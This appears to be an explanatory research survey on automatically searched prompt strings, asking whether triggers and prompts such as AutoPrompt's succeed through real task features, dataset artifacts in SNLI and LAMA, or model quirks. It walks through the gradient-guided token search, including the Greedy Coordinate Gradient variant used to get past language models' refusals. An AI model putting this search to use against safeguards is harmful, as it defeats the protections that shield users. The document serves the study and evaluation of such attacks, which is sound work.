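# Do automatically searched prompt strings generalize or exploit dataset artifacts?

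## What a searched string is and what could make it work

A searched string is a short sequence of words or word fragments that an algorithm chooses because adding it to a language model's input gives the best score on a set of labelled examples. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and those probabilities can change a lot when the surrounding text changes. The algorithm swaps one word fragment after another and keeps whatever improves the score, whether or not the result means anything to a person.

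The search often produces strings that look like nonsense. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for a string that would get the model RoBERTa to judge whether film reviews were favourable. The best one they found was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and a blank for the model to fill. It worked better than the sentence they had written by hand.

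Researchers have used searched strings to attack text classifiers, measure what models know, tune instructions and get past models' refusals. They have also used the strings to look for backdoors (secret triggers planted in training), tell models apart and defend them against attack. In all of these uses, a string may score high because it captures something about the task or only because it exploits an oddity in how the examples were collected. The score on those examples is not enough to tell which.

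### Tokens, models and the quantity to minimize

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that places it at a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The model calculates with these points rather than with the letters.

The search works on both masked and left-to-right models. A masked model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, fills in a blank anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. A left-to-right model, such as GPT-2 or a present-day chatbot, gives probabilities for the next token based on the tokens before it. Shin and colleagues note that the only adjustment needed for a left-to-right model is to put the blank at the end.

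To use either kind as a classifier, someone decides which tokens stand for which label, say "fantastic" for a favourable review and "terrible" for an unfavourable one. The loss on one example is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. A probability of 1 means a loss of 0, a probability of one half means a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 37% means a loss of 1. The search looks for the string t with the lowest average loss:

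minimize over t:  (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(t, xᵢ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs in the search set, yᵢ is the desired answer for xᵢ, f(t, xᵢ) is the model's output when given t with xᵢ, and L is the loss. The search set is separate from the model's training data.

The average matters because one string has to serve every input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) set the wanted answer to the same chosen output for all inputs, whether or not it was correct, and called the resulting strings triggers. Shin and colleagues used the same mathematics to obtain prompts, but set the wanted answer to the correct label for each input.

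### Gradient-guided search

There are far too many strings to try them all. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about 2.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Even changing only one token in a given five-token string gives about 150,000 alternatives, and measuring each one would require running the model on every example in the batch.

The shortcut comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to fool classifiers by changing single characters, one input at a time. It relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each coordinate of an embedding, how fast the loss rises as that coordinate grows. One run of the model forwards and one backwards produce the gradient, and from it the algorithm can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. Wallace and colleagues carried the idea over from single inputs to whole datasets by averaging the gradient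 over a batch of examples. The search then goes like this:

1. Start from a filler string, such as the word "the" repeated, and add it to every example in a batch.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the average gradient g at a position in the string.
3. Score every token w in the vocabulary as a replacement: score(w) = (e_w − e_old) · g, where e_w is the new token's embedding and e_old the current one's. This is the change in loss that a straight-line approximation predicts, so lower is better.
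4. Shortlist the tokens with the lowest scores, put each into the string in turn, and run the model to measure the actual loss.
5. Keep the best one and repeat with other positions and other batches.

Universal triggers, AutoPrompt and Greedy Coordinate Gradient share this core. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a way to get past refusals. It describes the search as a simple extension of AutoPrompt that considers replacements at all positions in each step, where AutoPrompt considers one. The papers' formulas are more alike than they look. AutoPrompt's score leaves out the old embedding, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the omitted term is the same for every candidate. The method is still in use. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes a search with a shortlist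 of 50 tokens followed by direct measurement. It also pairs each chosen token with a random one in the same position as a control, meaning a comparison run without the supposed source of success.

A single step can be worked out by hand. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token is at (0, 0) with a loss of 1.0, the gradient is (2, −1), and the shortlist holds two candidates.

| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Measured loss |
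|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3 | 0.7 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1 × 2) + (2 × −1) = 0 | not measured |
| C | (−2, 0) | (−2 × 2) + (0 × −1) = −4 | 0.9 |

C and A are on the shortlist. The gradient ranks C first, but the measured loss is lower for A, so A goes into the string. With a batch of one example, this change would raise the probability of the wanted answer from 37% to 50%.

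The gradient ranked the candidates in the wrong order because it gives the slope of the loss only at the current token, and the slope between that token and a replacement is unknown. Taken literally, C's score of −4 predicts a loss of −3, which is impossible because this kind of loss is never negative. The score also grows with the distance between the current token and its replacement, so it tends to favour distant tokens, for which the approximation is least reliable. C is further away than A. The search drops B without measuring its loss, so we don't know whether B would have beaten both.

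This difficulty arises in practice. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used the search for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a given internal feature of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They checked how well the gradient's ranking of tokens predicted real improvement. Among the top 1,024 tokens, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the large ones clustered near the top. The ranking also undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks. Across several runs from the same starting text, the typical gap between the best and worst results was a fifth of the strongest activation they knew from ordinary text.

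So the search returns one of many strings it could have found. Similarly, when Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different places, the results had similar losses, and they concluded that several effective triggers exist. It would be a mistake to read much into the words of a winning string before checking what its success depends on.

### Four reasons for a good score

**An accident of the sample.** A search that compares many strings on few examples will find some that do well by luck. If strings had no real effect and each got any given yes-or-no example right half the time, about one in a million would get all of 20 examples right. A search through several million such strings would probably find a perfect one, which would then get only about half of new examples right. With 1,000 examples, luck would matter much less, and the best of a million such strings would score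 only about 58%.

A **dataset artifact** is a regularity that predicts the label in one dataset because of how someone collected the data, but is not part of the task. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define it more precisely as a feature, either present in an input or absent, that correlates with the label in the collected data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. For example, some IMDB film reviews contain a rating, such as 8/10, so a model can find the label without using the rest of the review. When they changed the rating to 1 in favourable reviews and to 10 in unfavourable ones, the model's prediction flipped in 38 of 100 test reviews.

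A searched string can come to rely on an artifact in two ways. The model may have learned the artifact in training, so the string only has to trigger it, or the data used for the search may be unbalanced. In one standard dataset of sentence pairs, 56.7% are labeled "neutral", so a string that makes the model answer "neutral" every time will score 56.7% without the model understanding either sentence. Shin and colleagues list this among the limits of their own method, because on unbalanced data their prompts often just made the most common label more likely.

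**A quirk of one model.** Training leaves a model with odd responses to unusual input, and the search can find such input. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that machine-made prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rarer in the training data, and that a small subset of the model's internal activations is enough to tell them from natural text. This does not prove that any given string depends on a quirk, but it does mean that training gave the model little guidance on how to respond to these strings. Wallace and colleagues found more direct evidence. Removing a token from one of their reading-comprehension triggers always made it less effective on the model they had searched but could make it more effective on another, so some tokens helped only on the first model.

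The string may capture **a feature of the task**, such as what kind of answer to give, that would help wherever the task comes up. People who tune a prompt usually hope it works for this reason. For the task of naming a sports player's position, Shin and colleagues found a string that was ungrammatical but contained "striker" and "baseman".

These reasons can overlap, and artifacts are especially hard to distinguish from features of the task. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) observe in *Competency Problems* that work on artifacts typically doesn't specify how to tell a spurious correlation from a legitimate one. They argue that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. On that view, even "amazing" in a film review is suspect, since a reviewer can use the word about a dreadful film, though most people would call it fair evidence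 of a positive review. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that classifies reviews, they manually excluded sentiment words from the search, because a trigger like "amazing" would have taught them nothing.

A model that has learned an artifact from its training data has, in effect, also acquired a quirk, and other models trained on the same data will probably acquire it too.

### Four tests

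The practical way to tell apart the reasons a string might work is to test it on inputs, datasets or models for which it was not optimized. Success there is called transfer. When the data changes, the difference between the data on which the string was found and the data on which it is used is called a distribution shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) writes this as p(x₁, y₁) ≠ p(x₂, y₂), where x stands for inputs and y for labels. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), the shift can be in the distribution of inputs, in the distribution of labels given the inputs, or in both.

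**Fresh examples from the same source** involve no shift. If there are enough of them and the search never used them, a string that still scores well does not owe its score to an accident of the search sample. To guard against such accidents, Shin and colleagues used one batch of data to make the shortlist, another to choose from it, a third set to pick the final string and a fourth to report the result. But fresh examples carry the same artifacts, and the model has the same quirks, so this test cannot show whether the string relies on them.

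*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that searched prompts can do well on fresh examples even when they are unrelated to the task. The search was for readable prompts, and a filter removed those that referred to the task. For mathematics problems, for instance, it rejected any candidate containing words like "number" or "calculate". On test questions that the search had not used, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 60.1% for the best standard general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for a tool that writes prompts for the specific task. Luck cannot explain a margin of that size, but the fresh-examples test cannot identify the cause.

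**Testing the string on another dataset for the same task** can show whether it depends on dataset artifacts. If different people collected the second dataset in a different way, a string that depends on an artifact of the first should lose its advantage. The test cannot detect reliance on a quirk of the model, since the model stays the same, and it misses any artifact that the two datasets share. Shared artifacts are a real possibility. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* names SNLI and MultiNLI, two popular datasets for the same task, as particularly susceptible to artifacts, and links such flaws to how crowdworkers produce examples.

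Failure to transfer also needs careful interpretation. A prompt that Batorski and colleagues found for the model OLMo-3-7B on one set of mathematics problems scored 37.6% on a second set, almost level with the 38.7% of a prompt searched on that second set. A prompt found on medical exam questions scored only 14.2% on the first mathematics set, against 89.7%. But the task had changed too, and some of the drop may come only from the answer format, since the medical questions are multiple choice and the mathematics problems require a number. A string can also fail to transfer because the search was not set up to find one that would. When the same researchers searched on all seven benchmarks pooled together, a single prompt gave Qwen3.5-27B 73.3%, as good as seven separate prompts.

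**Another model** can reveal whether a string depends on a quirk of the first. If the string works as well on a model with a different design and different training, it does not. The results for OLMo's mathematics prompt were mixed. On Qwen3.5-0.8B it scored 37.8%, while a prompt searched for that model scored 53.2%, but on Llama-3.2-1B it came within about two points of the prompt searched for that model. Artifacts can easily pass this test. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers carried over to models of other designs, but they also note that all of these models had learned from the same dataset, so a shared artifact would produce the same result. Models can also be related in less obvious ways. Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings may have worked better on OpenAI's models because one of the models they had searched was itself trained on ChatGPT's output.

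*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a tuned prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another, and that this holds across different models. It attributes these failures to systematic mismatches between kinds of edit and kinds of task, rather than to random effects of the search. If that is right, a larger search set from the same source will not fix them.

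**An adaptive attacker** is an opponent who knows the method in use and changes behaviour to defeat it. Testing against one matters when someone relies on a string against other people, for example to recognize a stolen model or block an attack. New datasets and models differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the string, whereas an adaptive attacker picks the change that hurts the string most. The test can therefore rule out dependence on anything the attacker can easily change, whichever of the four reasons explains that dependence. It does not show which reason applies, and a string that relies on a real feature of the task may still fail.

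Most of the thinking about this test comes from work on defences for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attack be built after the defence is fully specified, and compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. It also recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each input. If one attack breaks half the inputs and a second breaks the other half, each alone suggests that the defence holds half the time, but an opponent who can choose between them would break every input. Attacks that ignore the defence are a weaker check, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls withstanding them "necessary but not sufficient".

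When a string survives an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

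## One-word triggers on a natural language inference dataset

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. When Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on this task, other researchers had already catalogued artifacts in its best-known dataset, so the triggers they found can be compared with clues that people had identified without an automatic search.

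The dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote hypotheses for photo captions, producing 570,152 labelled pairs. Each worker saw a caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

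### Clues in the hypotheses

Classifiers can label many pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and got 69.00% on SNLI.

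The clues came from shortcuts the workers took. An easy way to write a false caption is to say that the people are asleep or absent, and all 52 uses of "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted were in contradictions. The word "cat" is also a clue for contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. To write a true caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral captions they added a purpose or a detail, which made the captions longer. Gururangan and colleagues note that the example in the instructions follows several of these patterns and probably primed the workers.

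A high score without the premise can come from general knowledge rather than an artifact. Without the premise, Poliak and colleagues did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried. One of those six included hypotheses claiming that experts, or a campaign, were sentient. General knowledge is enough to judge many of these claims, but it gives no reason to think a caption is false because it mentions a cat.

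### One word in front of the hypothesis

Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the front of each hypothesis. They searched for the word on SNLI's development set, averaging the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). ESIM processes each sentence in order, while DA matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no information about word order. They then measured the drop in accuracy on the test set for both models and for DA-ELMo, a version of DA that the search had not used and whose embeddings vary with the surrounding text. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model labelled correctly.

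| True label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

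The test set has 10,000 pairs, about a third of them entailments, so ESIM classified roughly one of 3,300 entailments correctly when "nobody" was added in front. Chance in the search sample cannot explain a drop that large. Accuracy fell much less on contradiction examples, where the five best words lowered it by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA-ELMo.

These figures assume that the added word leaves the true label unchanged, which is debatable for "nobody". A person who had to interpret the ungrammatical sentence "Nobody some men are playing a sport" might well read it as a negation. "Championship" cannot be read that way, yet it reduced accuracy almost as much. The kind of error also depended on the word. DA classified 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions after "nobody" was added and 98.40% as neutral after "championship" was added, so the models' errors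 were not simply random failures on odd input.

### Measuring association with a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The table is based on an invented dataset of 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. It shows how many hypotheses contain each of three words, and the last column uses natural logarithms.

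| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 4 | 54 | log 2.7 = 0.99 |
| the | 200 | 200 | 200 | log 1 = 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | log 3 = 1.10 |

For "nobody", p(word, label) is 54/3,000, or 0.018. If the word and the label were unrelated, it would be 60/3,000 × 1/3, or about 0.0067, so they occur together 2.7 times as often as expected. "Zebra" scores even higher, although it appears in only one sentence. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to every count, as do Wallace and colleagues. The counts for "zebra" become 100, 100 and 101, which are almost even, while those for "nobody" become 102, 104 and 154, with contradiction still clearly the highest.

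Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by their PMI with each label and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word, and all ten triggers listed for that label were above the 97th percentile. Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were above the 98th. Of the ten for entailment, only five were above the 95th, while "conspicuous" was at the 22nd and "environments" at the 31st. The entailment triggers, which had the weakest associations with their label, were also the ones that mostly failed.

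They then reversed the comparison, taking the words with the highest PMI for contradiction and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses without any search. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". This is the more convincing evidence, because a gradient-based search could find words that work for many reasons, whereas PMI comes only from counting words and labels in the dataset. "Tv" has no negative meaning, and presumably marks contradictions because a person watching television is not doing whatever the caption describes.

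The comparison still lacks a control word that isn't associated with any label. Some of the accuracy drop on entailment examples might come from adding any word at all.

### Why no single word produces entailment

The triggers could push the models towards contradiction or neutral, but hardly ever towards entailment. When "joyously" was added to the front of contradiction hypotheses, DA classified 29.04% of them as neutral and 0.03% as entailment, the latter down from 5.10% without a trigger. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely mainly on overlap, the repetition of the premise's words in the hypothesis, to predict entailment. Overlap depends on both sentences, so one fixed word cannot match every premise. Adding any word that is missing from the premise also lowers the overlap, which may make the models less likely to predict entailment.

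In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used a dataset called HANS to test this reliance on overlap. They built its sentences from templates so that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, apart from small changes of form. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", but not in the other half, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

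Four models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" almost every time. On examples where that answer was wrong, DA and ESIM scored close to zero, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT did better on some kinds of sentence but still scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. MultiNLI contains few examples that would train models out of this behavior. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples labeled entailment and 261 that were not.

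SNLI has the same imbalance. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses that use only words from the premise are entailments.

The explanation fits the models' behavior, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it directly, and longer triggers complicate it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used Wallace and colleagues' method to search for eight words instead of one. The eight-word trigger cut ESIM's accuracy on contradiction examples from 79.83% to 23.02%, so the resistance of these examples clearly has limits. The trigger included "human", "objects" and "near", the sort of general words that go with entailment in SNLI, but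 accuracy alone doesn't show whether ESIM switched to entailment or to neutral.

### A different picture in reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers must be found in an accompanying paragraph. For each type of question, they chose a wrong answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it at the start of the paragraph. The attack success rate was the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the planted answer.

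To test for artifacts, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which words tend to appear near the answers to each type of question. They made 20 random combinations of the words with the highest PMI and kept the best one. The table compares this combination with the planted answer alone and with the searched trigger, all on BiDAF, the model used in the search.

| Question type | Planted answer alone (%) | With high-PMI words (%) | With searched words (%) |
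|---|---|---|---|
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

On SNLI, counting words reproduced nearly all of the damage. Here, it barely raised the success rate for "when" and "where" and slightly lowered it for "why". It raised the rate more for "who", but only to about half that of the searched trigger.

The triggers worked partly by exploiting the models' tendency to match the type of answer to the question word. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to that word alone, such as "where?", the triggers produced the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96.0% of the time for "why". A model could learn this tendency from paragraphs that usually contain only one plausible place or date. A dataset artifact may therefore still be involved, though counting neighbouring words would not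 reveal it.

Other parts of the triggers helped only on one model. The "where" trigger found with a single BiDAF model worked on only 5.9% of questions when the researchers tested it on a version with ELMo embeddings. They then trained a second BiDAF model that differed only in its random initialization, and searched for a trigger using both models. The new trigger worked on 30.7% of questions on the ELMo version, so much of the earlier failure came from the peculiarities of one training run. Deleting tokens that helped only on BiDAF raised the rate to 51.3%, though some of that gain came from choosing the deletions by testing them on the ELMo version itself.

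### Transfer to other models and other datasets

On SNLI, by contrast, transfer was almost perfect. The five best words lowered DA-ELMo's accuracy on entailment examples by an average of 90 points, slightly more than for the two models used in the search. A shared artifact is enough to explain this, since all three models were trained on the same pairs. DA-ELMo also has the same basic design as DA. The result does rule out that the triggers depend on the particular embeddings ESIM and DA used. A sharper test would be to train a model on pairs in which "nobody" is equally common under all three labels, and then try the trigger again.

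Song and colleagues did change the dataset, though for a different task. They trained one model on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and another of the same design on IMDB's reviews. They then searched for triggers on each model and tested them on the other. Their search method uses a text generator, so its triggers look more like ordinary phrases than Wallace and colleagues' do.

| Triggers found on | Tested on | Accuracy drop, positive reviews (points) | Accuracy drop, negative reviews (points) |
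|---|---|---|---|
| SST model | IMDB model | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| IMDB model | SST model | 33.67 | 30.05 |

These triggers cannot depend entirely on one dataset. But both datasets consist of opinions about films, so they may share artifacts. The triggers may also carry some real evidence about sentiment. Song and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from the search, but one phrase it found for changing the model's predictions on positive reviews to negative was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Words like "accident" and "empty" are gloomy, so it is reasonable for a model to treat them as weak signs of an unfavourable review.

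### Whether models use the clues without an attack

A successful trigger shows that a clue can outweigh the premise, but not how much a model depends on the clue in ordinary use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that simple models could solve through such clues and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis had a little girl riding an ox in a desert. They changed the setting in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

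A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. So its predictions usually followed the premise even when the hypothesis contained clues to the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that whether a model ignores part of its input depends on both the task and the dataset.

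Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether models rely on individual clues. They used one language model to rewrite examples so that a clue disappeared but the correct label stayed the same, and another to check the rewrites. They then measured whether the tested model became less inclined to give the label associated with the clue. Of ten clues in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the clue that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data. A strong association therefore doesn't establish that a model uses a clue. The rewriting can also change other things in the sentence, so the measured effects are upper limits.

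The two models had the same task training, so that training doesn't explain the difference between them. RoBERTa also scored about 74% on HANS, compared with 52% for BERT, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to RoBERTa's stronger pretraining.

### Newer models and newer datasets

Present-day chatbots learn from far more text than one inference dataset, but they have shown some of the same weaknesses. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. These phrases contain a negation but are always true, so unlike "nobody" they cannot change the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The negation did not cause the whole drop, because repeating phrases without one, such as "red is red", five times also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. On HANS, GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailment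 pairs in the basic overlap category, where DA and ESIM had scored almost zero. It scored 73.5% and 80.0% on the other two kinds of misleading pair.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports a less obvious clue. In several inference datasets, the verb in an entailed hypothesis tends to be more common in English than the verb in the premise. Llama-3-70B scored 84.25 out of 100 on examples that fit this pattern and 70.55 on examples that go against it. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, further training on inference data widened the gap from about 12 points to 23.

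This pattern is hard to call purely an artifact, because general words are usually more common than specific ones, and moving from specific to general is often valid. For example, if someone whispers to a friend, they talk to the friend. The pattern therefore helps a model with many real inferences but misleads it on the rest.

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the clues from new datasets. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses got 86% to 96% right, well above the scores on the human-written originals. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses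 seem to share some patterns.

More careful dataset construction may help. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models scored between 77 and 88 with the premise and between 21 and 29 without it, where chance is 33. But this check is weaker than those of 2018, because a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses might detect clues that a general-purpose model misses.

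Similar tests on multiple-choice questions give models the answer options but not the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the right option for 52.4% of 400 legal questions that had passed a filter, while DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, no better than chance. The options clearly contained usable information, but the models differed greatly in their ability to use it.

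That information need not be a superficial clue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options, and argues that some of their success came from legitimate strategies. In one less impressive case, a model picked the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen, and it failed after the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item.

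## AutoPrompt and the facts a language model knows

A searched string can also be used to measure what a model knows. If adding the string to a question lets a model correctly name more people's birthplaces, the model may have already known them and needed a better-worded question. Alternatively, the search may have picked up which answers are common and built a string that leads the model to give them. The higher score measures the model's knowledge only if the first explanation is right.

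### The LAMA benchmark

Most of this work uses LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation they wrote one template, such as "X was born in ___". Every answer is a single token, and the model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right token first out of a fixed list of about 21,000. The part of LAMA that later researchers mostly used has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. BERT-base, the smaller of two versions of BERT, got 31.1% right, averaged over the relations.

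Petroni and colleagues argued that such a figure is a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge, because another template might do better. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing, even though the database contains the facts.

The argument assumes that the template is only a question and contributes nothing to the answer. This assumption is reasonable for a template that someone wrote without looking at the answers, but less reasonable for one that an algorithm chose because it scored well on hundreds of them.

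Some answers are also much more common than others in LAMA. Always giving the most common answer for each relation in the test set would score 22.0% overall. This strategy gets only 1.8% on the two one-to-one relations, which link countries or regions and their capitals, compared with BERT-base's 68.0%. On many-to-many relations, such as "shares border with", it gets 22.0%, close to BERT-base's 24.7%.

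### AutoPrompt's higher score

Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt, their gradient-guided search, to try to measure more accurately how much a language model knows. For each relation, they collected up to 1,000 facts that were not in LAMA, and used 80% of them to search for a string and 20% to choose the best one. The string had five or seven tokens and went between the subject and the blank. They barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the search set, so that a string could not contain common answers.

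The seven-token strings scored 43.3%, compared with 31.1% for the handwritten templates and 34.1% for the best single prompts from an earlier method that mined and paraphrased sentences. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

No fact appeared in both the search set and the test set, so the strings cannot have gained from memorized test facts. They could still have gained from information about which answers are common, and one of the paper's results suggests they did. AutoPrompt led the handwritten templates by 19 points on test facts from the same collection as the search set, compared with 12 points on the other test set. But the handwritten templates also scored lower on the facts from that collection, so the two test sets differ in other ways too.

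### Predicting facts without a language model

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether it is as impossible as it seems to work out where John Donne was born from the fact that Dante was born in Florence. They fitted two simple classifiers, neither of which used a language model, to the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected.

The first, a class prior, always gave the relation's most common answer in the search set. It got 17.3% of LAMA right. For some relations this works very well, since 72% of the answers for "continent" are Antarctica and 60% of those for "native language" are French.

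The second was a Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name. It picks the object o with the highest score:

score(o) = P(o) · P(w₁|o) · P(w₂|o) · …

Here P(o) is the share of the relation's facts with object o, and P(w|o) is how often the word w occurs in the names of subjects with that object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the organizations in the search set are members of NATO and 5% are members of FIFA. If "football" makes up 0.1% of the words in the NATO members' names and 25% in the FIFA members' names, a name containing it scores 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 for NATO and 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 for FIFA. The classifier therefore predicts FIFA without using any facts about the organization beyond its name.

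Naive Bayes got 24.6% of LAMA right. It scored 59.6% on "member of", compared with 2.2% for the class prior, and 62.0% on "manufacturer", compared with 8.9%, since names like Chevrolet Impala include the maker. So the search set contains enough information to answer about a quarter of the test. Testing whether a short prompt can use that information requires a control.

### Controls with random weights

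The idea for the control came from research on probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. A probe may score well because the activations contain the property or because the probe learned the task from its own training examples.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a high score shows that the probe can memorize words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. A simpler linear probe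 scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. Accuracy on the real task alone would not have shown that the first probe was much better at memorizing words.

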